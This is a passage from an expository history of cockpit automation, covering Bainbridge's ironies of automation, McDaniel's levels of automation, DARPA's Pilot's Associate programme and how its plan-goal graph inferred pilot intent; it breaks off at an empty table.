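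The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge developed this into a general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, and they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, which tend to be the hard ones.

In Bainbridge's account, the operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring, because even a motivated person can keep watching for only about half an hour when little happens on the display. Monitoring is also an odd task to give the operator, who must check the work of a computer installed because it does the job better. Taking over requires skill and knowledge, and both fade without use. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work,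 but their successors never did any. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. McDaniel describes such a case, the fatal crash of a B-1A bomber. The pilot had forgotten that the system for shifting fuel to keep the aircraft balanced was in manual mode. When the crew moved the wings forward, the aircraft became badly unbalanced. The stability augmentation system masked the worsening handling until it was too late to recover.

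It is less clear how much of this applies to a fighter. McDaniel doubted that boredom was much of a problem there, as did Parasuraman and colleagues. But McDaniel thought monitoring caused a different problem in combat aircraft. A pilot who watches an automated system continuously can step in about one second after it fails. A pilot who is doing something else needs several seconds to notice the failure, work out what has happened and decide what to do. At 480 knots, the aircraft travels about a kilometre in four seconds. If the task is critical and the automation is not perfectly reliable, the pilot does not dare to look away, so the automation frees no attention for other work. McDaniel's example was automatic flight at high speed close to the ground. The system followed the terrain well, but its radar could not detect wires and towers. The pilot still had to look for them, so the system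 was useful only in clear daylight.

Parasuraman and colleagues found few experiments that tested whether people get worse at detecting failures when they only watch. In one, from 1981, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel changed how a tracking task responded to control, and people who had been steering noticed faster than people who had been watching. Wickens and other colleagues got the opposite result in 1987 with a task that involved no steering. People assigned customers to queues, then watched what they believed were a computer's assignments, and they detected the "computer's" errors better than their own. The comparison was flawed because the "computer's" assignments were replays of their own, so they had already seen the difficult cases. A third group of experiments used a simulated electronic-warfare display and found no difference in how much people remembered from it.

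In the most relevant result for pilots, from a helicopter simulation, automatic altitude hold improved performance and pilots reported low workload, but they responded more slowly to unexpected events while hovering. The losses in these studies appeared in continuous control tasks, so Bainbridge's argument may apply more strongly to automated flying than to expert systems, which mainly advise on decisions. The later experiments on over-reliance tested advice directly.

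### Unreliable avionics

According to McDaniel, the computer would end up controlling the flight path if designers took the shift towards managing systems far enough. Military pilots rejected this for the more practical reason that the automation could not fly as well or as reliably as they could. They had also learned from experience to distrust computers that accepted bad data from sensors, to check those computers constantly and to resist full automation of critical functions.

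General Robert Russ, commander of the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command, took a similar view of avionics in 1988. McDaniel reports that Russ considered its reliability a major problem and thought software and systems integration were becoming too complex and expensive. A completely new generation of digital equipment arrived every few years. McDaniel thought the rush to automate before the equipment had proved useful and reliable was making the whole aircraft perform worse.

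Russ was talking about avionics in general, but an expert system is also affected by faults in the equipment that supplies its facts. If a recommendation depends on five independent inputs, each correct 98 per cent of the time, about one recommendation in ten will rest on at least one false input, even if every rule is right.

The objection does not apply to all automation. People could not fly the Space Shuttle without computers. NASA ran four flight-control computers at once and added a backup from a different contractor, with different programmers, so that one mistake would be unlikely to affect them all. Pilots accepted this arrangement because they had no alternative and the designers had spent a great deal on reliability. Few cockpit decision aids were as necessary or had as much spent on making them reliable.

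### Combat that nobody foresaw

Designers can anticipate equipment faults more easily than they can anticipate an enemy's new tactics. The problem of unexpected tactics was the subject of a public dispute over the plan that included the Pilot's Associate.

*Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, presented expert systems as a remedy for the inflexibility of existing computers. Its example was a computerised radar from a recent war that was supposed to track aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, who had the same radar, found that four aircraft could defeat it by approaching together and then splitting in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar tried to follow the centre of the group and lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not program it. Engineers at home had to write and test new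 software and fly it out, which took several days even in a crash programme. DARPA argued that people could change an expert system's knowledge base quickly, and that the system could explain its reasoning to them.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, made the same case to the House Armed Services Committee. According to a trade newspaper's report, reposted by Newman (1984) in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, he said that current computers had inflexible program logic and limited ability to adapt to unexpected enemy actions. He promised "adaptive, intelligent computers" to overcome this.

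Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published their critique nine months later, in December 1984. They were leading members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace to a 1981 mailing list about the danger of nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In a version reprinted in Computers and People (1985), they summarised DARPA's argument that battles were becoming too fast for people without computers and too unpredictable for existing computers, so the armed forces needed better ones. They thought this overlooked the possibility that in some situations neither people nor computers can decide reliably.

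The three critics' main argument was that any program without common sense is liable to be brittle. If you give a friend directions to your house, you do not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre. The friend will draw on a huge background of experience, and nobody can say in advance which part of it will matter. People rarely notice that they are using this knowledge, so knowledge engineers cannot simply ask for it and write it down.

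They pointed to false alarms in America's missile-warning systems, caused by such things as a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape on the wrong machine. Each time, people with common sense had had enough time to recognise the alarm as false. The Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd, who later led the same group, also cited the moon incident. In Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, he argued that expert systems greatly increased the potential for such errors.

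The two sides were partly making different comparisons. Cooper compared expert systems with older programs, and the critics compared them with people. Expert systems could be easier to change than older programs and still fail the first time an enemy does something new. In DARPA's radar example, a better program might have shortened the repair from days to hours, but people would still have had to notice the failure and work out its cause, and the four aircraft would already have got through. A quick repair is also doubtful for a large system because, as Martin noted, new rules tend to disturb old ones.

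The critics opposed relying on automated decisions where a mistake could be devastating, and nuclear weapons were their main concern. They did not object to AI research or to military projects as such. A decision aid that recommends an airfield leaves the decision to a pilot, who has common sense. But the critics' examples depended on people having time to step in. In a 20-second fight, a pilot may not have time to question the advice, so the objection is stronger in the same situations that gave air forces their best reason to want a decision aid.

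Parasuraman and colleagues describe a compromise that Barrett and Donnell proposed in 1989. Because an enemy deliberately makes combat unpredictable, people would assess the situation, which Barrett and Donnell regarded as inductive reasoning, and the computer would work out the consequences. This is close to the division of tasks Fitts proposed in 1951, but Barrett and Donnell gave a better reason for it.

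### Levels of automation

A pilot and a machine can share a task in many ways, though much of this dispute treats it as belonging to one or the other. McDaniel defined ten levels of automation above fully manual control. The table applies some of them, with invented details, to the task of releasing decoys when the aircraft detects a missile.

| McDaniel's level | What happens after the missile warning |
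|---|---|
| 0: No automation | The pilot chooses the decoys and releases them. |
| 2: Advice | The display recommends a decoy pattern. The pilot selects and releases it. |
| 5: Choice of options | The display lists two patterns and waits for the pilot to choose one. |
| 6: Action by consent | The system prepares a pattern and waits, indefinitely if necessary, for the pilot to press "go". |
| 7: Action with a veto | The system prepares a pattern and releases it after two seconds unless the pilot cancels. |
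| 9: Monitored automation | The system releases the decoys at once. The pilot can watch and stop it but cannot change the pattern. |
| 10: Total automation | The system releases the decoys at once, and the pilot does not need to watch. The pilot can still switch the function off. |

The level does not depend on how the program works. At level 5, an expert system could work out the two patterns during the flight, or the pilot could have entered them before take-off.

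Suppose the warning comes ten seconds before the missile would hit, and the decoys must leave the aircraft at least four seconds before impact, which leaves six seconds to release them. A distracted pilot may lose five of those before responding. If the machine only gives advice, and the pilot needs three more seconds to read it, select the pattern and release the decoys, they leave two seconds too late. With action by consent, the pilot only has to press a button, which is just possible in the remaining second. With a two-second veto, the decoys go out in time even if the pilot never notices the warning.

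The veto is less useful if the warning is false. The same distracted pilot needs five seconds to notice the warning but has only two to cancel, so for this pilot level 7 is no different from full automation. A delay of more than five seconds would give the pilot time to cancel, but the system would then release the decoys no sooner than it would with consent. Consent and veto therefore demand about the same attention from the pilot, but differ in what happens when the pilot does nothing.

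That makes it possible to say roughly when each is better. Let p be the chance that a warning is real, L the loss if a real missile meets no decoys, and C the cost of releasing decoys for nothing. If the pilot does nothing, releasing them is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

If losing the aircraft is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a set of decoys, automatic release is worthwhile even when only about one warning in 1,000 is real. This calculation leaves out the aircraft's limited supply of decoys. A run of false warnings could use them up before a real missile arrives, so each wasted set is a greater loss than the one before.

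The same calculation gives a different result for weapons, because firing at the wrong aircraft could kill a friendly crew or a planeload of passengers. McDaniel used a fixed rule here rather than a calculation. The pilot must give informed consent before any weapon fires, because he thought the pilot could not delegate that authority. His 16 rules also require an override for every automated function, a display of the time left before a delayed action, and that the system ask the pilot before taking over if the pilot seems incapacitated.

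According to Parasuraman and colleagues, the designers of the Pilot's Associate also regarded the pilot's consent as crucial. They envisaged the system acting without it only when a failure to act would have immediate and dire consequences. The decoys meet that condition, but using them is also a critical function, and McDaniel thought higher levels of automation were better suited to functions that were highly reliable and not very critical. Designers therefore have to weigh the shortage of time, which favours a high level, against the harm a mistake could do, which favours a low one. McDaniel admitted that nobody had the data to show which level was acceptable for a given reliability.

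### What theory alone cannot settle

Parasuraman and colleagues described most of the available design guidance for adaptive automation as "armchair" analysis and opinion based on earlier systems. They wrote that nobody had yet shown reliably, in a laboratory, simulator or cockpit, that the adaptive approach worked.

Psychological theories of attention can sometimes lead a designer to opposite decisions about which tasks to give the computer. Wickens's multiple-resource theory holds that people have separate, limited capacities, such as those for seeing and hearing or for words and spatial patterns. Two tasks interfere when together they demand too much of the same capacity. A pilot following a target on one screen and a route on another uses the same visual and spatial capacity for both, so under this theory the computer should take one of the tasks. Tim Shallice's theory of attention allows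 that training can combine two demanding tasks into a single larger skill. If the pilot has already combined them, the computer's help may be unnecessary and could disrupt that skill. Shallice's theory also implies that a pilot who gets a task back after a long interval may need time to recover the skill, while resource theories predict no such delay.

Both theories are plausible, and which one better describes a fighter pilot may depend on the tasks and how much the pilot has practised them together. Finding out requires trials with trained pilots that last long enough for their skills to develop or fade. McDaniel noted that designers also lacked an agreed way to measure when the benefits of automation outweighed its problems. Experiments can supply part of such a measure, such as how often a system is wrong and how quickly pilots notice. But an air force has to judge the values of L and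 C itself, by deciding how many mistaken actions it will accept to save one aircraft.

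## How the Pilot's Associate programme began and ended

Two teams of contractors were building the Pilot's Associate, the best known of the cockpit expert systems, while McDaniel was asking for data on how much automation a fighter pilot could accept. DARPA announced the programme in 1983, and the Air Force managed most of the work. The last demonstration took place in June 1992, and no squadron ever received the system.

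### What DARPA promised the pilot

DARPA wrote in its Strategic Computing plan that incoming data and messages regularly overwhelmed pilots in combat, and that the dozens of switches, buttons and knobs on their control handles could do the same, but it gave no measurements. It proposed a group of expert systems to do routine chores and to act without asking where the pilot had arranged it beforehand. A more advanced version would do things no pilot could, such as spotting the first faint signs of a malfunction.

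Each associate would also learn its own pilot's preferences. If the wing was damaged, the associate might reset the controls to the sensitivity that pilot liked. It would store the tactics of experienced pilots to help those on their first day of combat, and would exchange some of what it had learned with other associates. Much of this went beyond relieving workload, since DARPA was also offering to make up for pilots' inexperience.

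The associate would need nine knowledge bases, on subjects from geography to enemy aircraft. DARPA estimated that just monitoring the engine power, electrics and hydraulics could take several thousand rules, which a computer would have to process perhaps 100 times faster than was then possible. DARPA planned to try the associate in simulators, then in research aircraft, and finally to compare pilots' combat performance with and without it on instrumented flight ranges. The comparison would have been a good test of whether pilots fought better, but it would not have shown whether their workload fell.

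The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) put the Pilot's Associate among the seven uses of the new computers with the highest military payoff. The board's panel also warned that a life-or-death application might need 10,000 rules and an answer in one second, whereas a typical laboratory demonstration had about 100 rules and a day to answer. Collecting the rules might cost more than everything else combined. The panel's members disagreed about how soon any of this would work, and there was concern that optimism would distort the next decade's purchases.

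The panel's support was less independent than it looks. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA paid for the study, and one of its purposes was to win over the Pentagon.

### An application that Congress could picture

Roland and Shiman trace the choice of applications to a dispute inside DARPA. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted money for better chips, faster computers and artificial intelligence, and expected military uses to follow. He compared the research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose explorers could not have described in advance what they would find.

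Robert Cooper, the director, believed in the research but did not think he could sell it in that form. He had privately sounded out members of Congress and their aides, who liked the idea but told him he would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal to get $600 million or $700 million of new money. Salisbury (2020) goes further in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, writing that Congress made the funding conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. Few politicians could judge the value of a faster processor for symbolic reasoning, so a computerised crew member, which anyone could picture, was easier to sell.

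Kahn's draft of May 1983 left the pilot's assistant to a second phase. Cooper was still dissatisfied. In September, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a newly recruited computer scientist, rewrite the plan. The October version put the applications first. They were supposed to "pull" the technology along by requiring more than it could yet do. The Air Force was to get the associate, the Army a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle and the Navy a battle-planning system.

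DARPA listed eight considerations for choosing these applications. One was a major increase in defence capability in realistic combat. Most of the others concerned the research or its customers, such as whether an application would drive development of the technology, whether it would teach engineers something new, and whether the mix would involve all three services. Relieving overloaded operators was not on the list. The applications accounted for $48 million of the $295 million budget planned for the first three years.

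The overload was not necessarily a pretext. The Army's helicopter simulations showed that it occurred in some phases of flight, whatever DARPA's reasons for mentioning it. But the sales pitch is poor evidence of what DARPA believed. Kahn first justified the spending by citing competition with Japan, and by May 1983 the justification cited the Soviet Union instead. When the two historians later asked veterans of Strategic Computing to name one of its documents that could be taken at face value, the veterans could not think of any.

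Cooper's reasoning affected what the engineers had to build. The Pilot's Associate was supposed to meet two needs. Overloaded pilots needed help soon, which favoured a modest aid made from proven parts, but a research agency that wanted to advance technology needed an application that existing technology could not deliver.

### The contracts and the next fighter

DARPA had nothing similar under way in 1983, and its description of the associate was vague. It paid several companies for studies, which led to a design with five cooperating expert systems. The Air Force's Wright Aeronautical Laboratory in Ohio then did most of the planning. One of its scientists recalled that the statement of work became "almost philosophical", without the usual performance specifications. This gave the contractors freedom to explore but made it harder to judge later whether they had delivered.

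The Air Force wanted the system, and support for it extended beyond researchers. Air Force laboratories were already studying artificial intelligence, and the vice commander of Tactical Air Command, which operated the fighters, supported the programme. A task force of experienced flight crews and engineers guided the design, so the people who would have used the associate had a say in it.

In February 1986 the government chose two teams. Lockheed led a team of eight companies and universities, which received a $13.2 million contract to work on air-to-air combat. McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three companies, which received $8.8 million to work on attacking ground targets. The companies agreed to pay half the cost. If the contract figures were the government's half, the companies put in another $22 million.

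Roland and Shiman write that the companies paid because they expected the work to give them an advantage in the competition for the Advanced Tactical Fighter, the Air Force's next big aircraft contract. The companies may also have believed in the associate, and they presumably thought the Air Force would value one. But an impressive demonstration, or just knowing the customer better, could help a company win the order even if the associate never made a pilot less busy. Lockheed's team won the contract in 1991 with the aircraft that became the F-22, but that is no evidence that the associate helped.

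### The demonstrations

Boeing carried out a separate project for DARPA and the Wright laboratory, which Pohlmann and Payne (1988) describe in *Pilot's Associate Demonstration One*. The project produced four prototype expert systems. One assessed the situation, one planned the mission and one coordinated the work. The fourth, which received most of the attention, used their results to manage the information in the cockpit. Boeing demonstrated the systems first on their own, on a computer built for symbolic reasoning, and then connected to an engineering flight simulator. The project showed that engineers could connect several expert systems to a simulated aircraft, but it did not show that pilots flew better with them.

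Lockheed gave a more ambitious demonstration in March 1988. In a simulated flight, its system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when the mission changed, advised the pilot on evading a threat and released flares. The computers took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight, according to a case study by the Good Science Project, a science-policy organisation.

The system was therefore six times too slow. If the computing was spread evenly over the flight, ten minutes after take-off it would have processed only the first 100 seconds. Its advice would then be about eight minutes late, which a pilot might tolerate for a fuel valve but not for a missile. Nobody can fly a normal mission with an assistant that takes six minutes to process each minute of flight, so the demonstration could show that the advice was sensible but not that it reduced the pilot's workload.

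The Good Science Project does not count the slowness as a delay to the programme. Much of the software was not running on the fastest machines, and the planners expected to move it to parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once, by about 1990. Their expectation was reasonable, because a sixfold improvement would take just under four years if computing speed doubled every 18 months.

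Expert systems had to do more than keep up with events. DARPA's 1983 timetable called for them to run at five times real time by 1993, so that they could simulate 100 seconds of events in 20 seconds. A program needs a margin like this to compare several escape routes before the pilot has to choose one. Reaching that speed from the March 1988 result required a 30-fold improvement, which would have taken until mid-1995 at the same rate of doubling.

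McDonnell's team performed poorly in March 1988, and its contract ended in 1990. An Air Force participant described its work as "almost five years of failure interrupted by intermittent success".

The developers held a second successful demonstration in November 1989. By then they had rewritten programs in faster languages, moved some of the expert systems to faster machines, and made the system reason from less perfect sensor data. The last change was probably the most important, because a simulator can supply the exact position of every aircraft and a real radar cannot.

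### Why it never reached a squadron

Carl Lizza, an Air Force officer who managed the programme for much of its life, called Lockheed's March 1988 demonstration "the pinnacle of the program". The trouble began shortly afterwards when, according to Roland and Shiman, DARPA shocked Lizza and others by ordering the Air Force to stop exploring and deliver a finished product for an existing aircraft, using computers that were already available.

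The order followed a change in DARPA's role. In 1986 a presidential commission on defence management had recommended that the agency build more prototypes of equipment for the field. DARPA set up an office for this and moved the Pilot's Associate into it. Money was also short. In June 1988 a House committee recommended cutting off the programme's funds because of expected budget shortfalls and doubts that the system would ever enter service. Clinton Kelly, who had helped to define the applications at DARPA, had a theory that the recommendation might have come from a group in the Air Force that favoured drones and saw the associate as a threat to them.

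The Good Science Project gives a different account, in which the Air Force was so pleased with the 1988 demonstration that it chose to aim for a system that could fly missions within three years. Roland and Shiman's account seems better supported because it comes from Lizza, who was there, but it is still one man's recollection from an unpublished paper.

The decision, whoever made it, left the engineers with fewer ways to solve the speed problem. During 1986, DARPA had already cut its spending on new computer designs from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million and bought fewer of the new parallel machines. Lockheed's engineers now had to make the system run in real time on existing equipment. They replaced a loosely connected design, in which the expert systems exchanged results through a common store called a blackboard, with a more conservative one that connected them closely.

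Faster computers alone would not have been enough. Banks and Lizza (1991) reviewed the programme's lessons in *Pilot's Associate* while the work was still under way. Sheila Banks was the programme's chief engineer. In their conclusion, which the Good Science Project quotes, they wrote that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology", including methods for reasoning under uncertainty, techniques for modelling the pilot, and development tools. They added that the lack of good ways to verify such a system was becoming a problem.

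Uncertainty is hard for a rule-based program to handle. In an invented example, a contact is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and two sensors, each 80 per cent reliable, then indicate that it is hostile. If the sensors make their mistakes independently, each report multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by four, bringing them to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94 per cent. But if both reports depend on the same missing radio reply, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 80 per cent. A simple if-then rule cannot represent these probabilities or the dependence between the reports. A program with thousands of rules would have to keep track of which conclusions rest on the same evidence, even as that evidence changed.

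Each of Lockheed's expert systems had its own objective, and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. To choose between their recommendations, the associate had to infer what the pilot was trying to do, which was hard. Lockheed used a plan-goal graph for this, and it was one of the programme's more lasting ideas.

The associate also had to interpret what enemy aircraft were doing. According to the Good Science Project, it could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the two aircraft would end up after them. An opponent who begins to turn may be attacking or leaving, and the two can look the same for the first few seconds. If the aircraft are closing at 1,000 metres a second, waiting five seconds to be more certain brings them five kilometres closer. Earlier advice gives the pilot more time to act but is more likely to be wrong.

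The final demonstration, in June 1992, was officially an "unqualified success". Lizza thought the programme had failed, and wrote that the behaviour of the cockpit displays was "anything but intelligent or intuitive". Roland and Shiman found no Pilot's Associate in operational use by the end of the decade.

### A narrower job: NASA's flight status monitor

At about the time DARPA was planning the associate, engineers at NASA's Dryden flight research centre in California were working on Duke and Regenie's flight status monitor, the much smaller expert system described earlier. It used signals from the flight controls to work out the controls' condition, what they could still do and which emergency procedure applied.

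The monitor was closer to the control of the aircraft than most of the Pilot's Associate, and in some ways it was easier to write. Engineers had designed the flight controls and could list every signal. No one was trying to deceive the monitor, and it could report a failed backup system without guessing the pilot's intentions. Part of the Pilot's Associate did similar work, and the stuck fuel valve was a problem of this kind. The harder problems were in the parts that dealt with tactics.

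DARPA would not necessarily have done better by sticking to fault diagnosis. The monitor was experimental too, and it would have been little help to a pilot in a 20-second fight. Its narrow task also carried risks. The monitor could recommend ejection, so a false signal at the wrong moment could have led a pilot to abandon a working aircraft. Bad tactical advice can do as much harm, but a pilot can often look outside or at the radar and disagree, whereas a claim about the inside of a flight-control computer is harder to check.

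### Failure, or research that did its job

The programme failed if its aim was to put a working associate in fighters. The Good Science Project argues that it had other aims too, and that it should not count as a failure by Cooper's standards. The programme showed researchers what their methods would have to do in a real application and exposed gaps that nobody had noticed in the laboratory. DARPA also expects most of its projects to fail, and by some estimates as many as 85 per cent do.

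Salisbury is much harsher about Strategic Computing as a whole, which spent more than $1 billion over ten years and fell far short of its goals. In her view, the programme failed even though it produced a few valuable results. But the two Pilot's Associate contracts made up only about 2 per cent of that spending. Her main complaint is that DARPA never got the general-purpose artificial intelligence it had promised, which is only partly a criticism of the associate.

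The problem with this defence is that almost any overambitious project succeeds if discovering that the technology does not exist counts as success. A fairer test is whether the associate's needs changed what researchers elsewhere did. They probably did in speech recognition. DARPA had asked for programs that could understand a pilot in a noisy cockpit, and by 1987 Texas Instruments had a 200-word system installed in F-16s for pilots to test. There is little evidence of a similar effect on the other technologies. The Good Science Project itself notes that the associate's managers had no authority over the researchers whose work they were waiting for, and Banks and Lizza were still listing the missing methods in 1991, five years after the contracts began.

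The argument from research also applies much better to the first two years than to the last four. Until the spring of 1988 the engineers were free to try things that might not work, and Lizza thought they were doing well. After that they had to use available computers and cautious designs, so they were no longer pushing the technology very far, and they still did not produce an associate that pilots could use.

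## How a cockpit associate reasons

The Pilot's Associate never entered service, but the US Army extended its design in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for helicopters. CAMA, the German assistant for transport crews, addressed many of the same problems. All three were associate systems, sets of cooperating decision aids that track what the crew is trying to do and adapt their help to it. Their designers had to keep the separate programs consistent with one another and with the intentions of a pilot who was too busy to explain them.

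### The five parts of the Pilot's Associate

Banks and Lizza describe two programs that assessed the situation, two that made plans and one that interacted with the pilot. The table adds details of McDonnell's ground-attack version, which Lizza, Banks and a colleague described in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991).

| Part | What it takes in | What it passes on |
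|---|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Sensor reports on threats, targets and friendly forces | What each threat is doing, how urgent it is and which parts of the route it endangers |
| System status | The condition of the fuel, sensors, weapons, navigation and other equipment | What the aircraft can still do |
| Tactics planner | Immediate threats | A response, such as a manoeuvre or the use of jammers |
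| Mission planner | The briefed plan and anything that upsets it | A revised route, with times and fuel |
| Pilot interface | The pilot's actions and the other parts' results | Displays for the pilot, and the pilot's apparent goals for the other parts |

In one of McDonnell's test missions, the aircraft is flying at 450 knots, 200 feet above the ground, when the radar of an unknown missile site comes on. Situation assessment determines whether the radar is searching or already tracking the aircraft, and how soon the site could fire. It also marks the stretches of the route that are now at risk and adds the site to a "danger map", which gives each point a value based on missile range and radar coverage.

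The tactics planner then chooses between avoiding the site and evading it, based mainly on distance. If there is time to avoid it, the mission planner searches the danger map for a few widely spaced waypoints, fills in a detailed route between them, and adjusts speed and fuel so the aircraft still reaches the target on time. System status reports whether the equipment the plan depends on is working, and the pilot interface selects what to display.

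### Conflicting advice

This sequence works well as long as the programs' objectives are compatible. In a hypothetical case, the missile site appears when the aircraft is already late and its engine is running hot. The tactics planner, designed to keep the aircraft safe for the next minute, recommends a hard turn away at full power. The mission planner, designed to get it to the target on time, recommends holding the heading. System status recommends reducing power to save the engine. Each recommendation is right for its own objective, so better rules inside any one program would not remove the conflict.

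The parts may also work from slightly different facts. In McDonnell's revised version, each part posted its results to a blackboard whenever they were ready, so one part might plan from a position the aircraft had already left. *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990) discusses how hard it was to reconcile the differing requirements of the parts' designers and to get both the designers and their programs to communicate.

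McDonnell's team coordinated the programs through a task network, a shared outline of the mission that divided large tasks into smaller ones. Each plan depended on assumptions, such as that no missile site could reach the route. When an assessor found that an assumption no longer held, it posted an "exception". The program handled the exception within the affected task if it could, and otherwise passed it up to the larger task that contained it. If the exception reached the top of the network, a coordinating program called the System Executive took over.

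The System Executive gave the other parts new tasks and set a deadline, importance and required level of detail for each. In the invented case, it might require a rough escape route within two seconds but allow the mission planner longer to find a new route to the target. McDonnell's engineers built a prototype on this principle, which searched for the best response when there was enough time and otherwise produced an acceptable one.

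A fixed order of importance cannot settle every conflict, though. Most pilots would turn away from the missile site, but a pilot ten seconds from the target might continue. One of the System Executive's functions was to keep the associate's goals consistent with the pilot's, so the associate had to find out what the pilot's goals were.

### Why the associate did not simply ask

According to Rouse and colleagues, the designers wanted the associate to give expert recommendations without questioning the pilot during air combat. In the invented encounter described earlier, the two aircraft met 40 seconds after the first radar contact. A question that took five seconds to hear and answer would take an eighth of that time. It would also tend to come at a bad moment, because pilots change their intentions when something unexpected happens.

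Pilots can state some intentions briefly. In *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, which describes the interface for McDonnell's team, McCoy and Boys give the example of "fence check", a single command that starts a sequence of preparations. But they thought pilots had little time to train a computer to understand their needs, so the system would have to infer other intentions from the pilot's use of the stick, throttle, switches and touchscreens, and perhaps from where the pilot was looking.

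McCoy and Boys proposed intent estimation, which reversed an existing design technique. Designers already used models of human performance to predict what an operator would do. These models go from a situation to its demands, then to a plan, a procedure and finally an action. Intent estimation starts with the action and works back to the procedure, the purpose and finally the situation that prompted it. This is harder because the same action can serve many purposes.

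### The plan-goal graph

The Pilot's Associate did this reasoning with a plan-goal graph, a network that links mission goals to the plans and actions that could achieve them. William Rouse, who had proposed adaptive aiding in the 1970s, worked on it with John Hammer. Their paper *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems* illustrates the method with a small graph for the landing gear.

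A pilot who raises the landing gear may be climbing after take-off, abandoning a landing to try again, preparing to land with the gear up, or "cycling" the gear (raising and lowering it in the hope that it will lock). An interpretation link joins the action to each of these four plans, and a rule on each link specifies when that plan is a reasonable explanation. For most aircraft, a gear-up landing makes sense only if no more than one of the three legs works after several attempts.

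Exclusion links prevent incompatible plans, such as a normal landing and a low-thrust landing, from being active together. Information links connect each plan to the information the pilot needs to carry it out. For example, when the plan for a normal landing becomes active, the interface can show a map of the airport and the radio frequencies.

With the graph in place, intent estimation works roughly as follows.

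1. Record an action by the pilot.
2. Follow the interpretation links up to the plans that could explain the action, and drop those whose rules do not fit.
3. Continue up through goals and larger plans until the search reaches one that is already active.
4. Make the plans and goals along that path active, switch off any that they exclude, and display the information they require.
5. If no path fits, pass the action to an error monitor, because the pilot has either made a mistake or started something new.

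### A hard turn and a release of flares

In this invented example, a fighter is flying low towards its next waypoint, which is straight ahead. The pilot's active goals are to survive and reach the target. The pilot sees a smoke trail, turns hard right and a second later releases flares, which decoy heat-seeking missiles. No sensor has reported a missile.

The search starts from the pilot's right turn and finds four plans that could explain it: flying to the waypoint, attacking a target, avoiding another aircraft and evading a missile. The waypoint is ahead and there is no target to the right, so the rules eliminate the first two. The turn alone does not show whether the pilot is avoiding an aircraft or a missile. Once the pilot releases the flares, only evading a missile explains both actions. That plan serves the already active goal of survival, so the search ends.

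The associate now makes "evade missile" active, and an exclusion link switches off "fly to the waypoint". The display replaces the route with threats, terrain and the number of flares left, and the mission planner stops recommending a turn back on course.

McCoy and Boys suggested that a system might express its belief in an explanation as a probability. If missile evasion has a probability of 20 per cent after the turn and collision avoidance has 80 per cent, the flares can reverse the order. If pilots release flares in 80 per cent of missile evasions and in 1 per cent of turns to avoid an aircraft, the probability of evasion becomes

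(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 95 per cent.

This depends on how the designer wrote the rule for "evade missile". If the rule requires a sensor to have reported a missile, the search will reject the correct explanation and the associate will treat a life-saving turn as a possible error. Rouse and Hammer use the low-thrust landing to warn against this kind of rule. The rule for that landing should check whether the pilot is using limited thrust rather than whether the engine is in trouble, because a pilot with a healthy engine may be practising. Intent estimation has to describe what the pilot is doing, rather than work out what the pilot should do, as a planner does.

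The pilot's behaviour can also provide evidence about the situation outside the aircraft. McCoy and Boys proposed comparing the situation inferred from the pilot's actions with the one reported by the other expert systems. If the pilot seems to be evading a missile and the sensors show none, either the associate has misread the pilot or the sensors have missed a missile. Even if the sensors have missed one, the associate has no position for it, so it can keep the route off the screen and count the flares but cannot recommend which way to turn.

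McCoy and Boys list several ways the system could respond when the pilot's behaviour does not match expectations. It could revise its estimate of what the pilot is doing, supply a step the pilot left out, warn that the action does not suit the situation, or infer that the pilot has lost track of events. They do not give a rule for choosing among these responses. The choice matters because a warning that would save a confused pilot would distract one who had a good reason for the action.

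### Arranging the cockpit in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

In the Army's associate, a component called the Cockpit Information Manager estimated the crew's intentions and adapted the cockpit. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) explains that it relied on two shared stores of information. The context model held the current estimate of the state of the aircraft and the world. The task network held the tasks the crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative ways of doing them. It was tailored to the planned mission before take-off, and during the flight its tasks were marked as expected, active or completed based on events and the pilots' actions.

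Miller thought that organising the system around tasks suited Army helicopters, because their crews train extensively in set procedures. If a sensor detected an unexpected enemy on the way to the target, the network automatically activated a task called "actions on contact". The sensors could not detect some threats, such as small-arms fire, so the intent estimator compared the pilot's evasive manoeuvres, weapon movements and radio calls with stored patterns and could activate the task itself.

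Each change in the active tasks set off a new round of decisions. The manager chose who should do each task, looked up what information that person would need, and assigned the information to screens, symbols or sounds. It then estimated the crew's workload and scored the arrangement. If there was time, it looked for an arrangement with a better score, and when time ran out it used the best one so far.

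The manager could choose only among divisions of work that the crew had approved, which Miller calls "legal" options. For the spot report, a message sent after meeting the enemy, the pilots might allow the copilot to handle it alone, the machine to handle it with the copilot's final approval, or the machine to handle it alone. They could also mark one of these as strongly preferred.

The table shows how such a preference might compete with workload. Both the numbers and the method of adding them are invented. A lower total is better.

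| Who handles the report | Workload in a quiet minute | Workload in a busy minute | Penalty for going against preference | Quiet total | Busy total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
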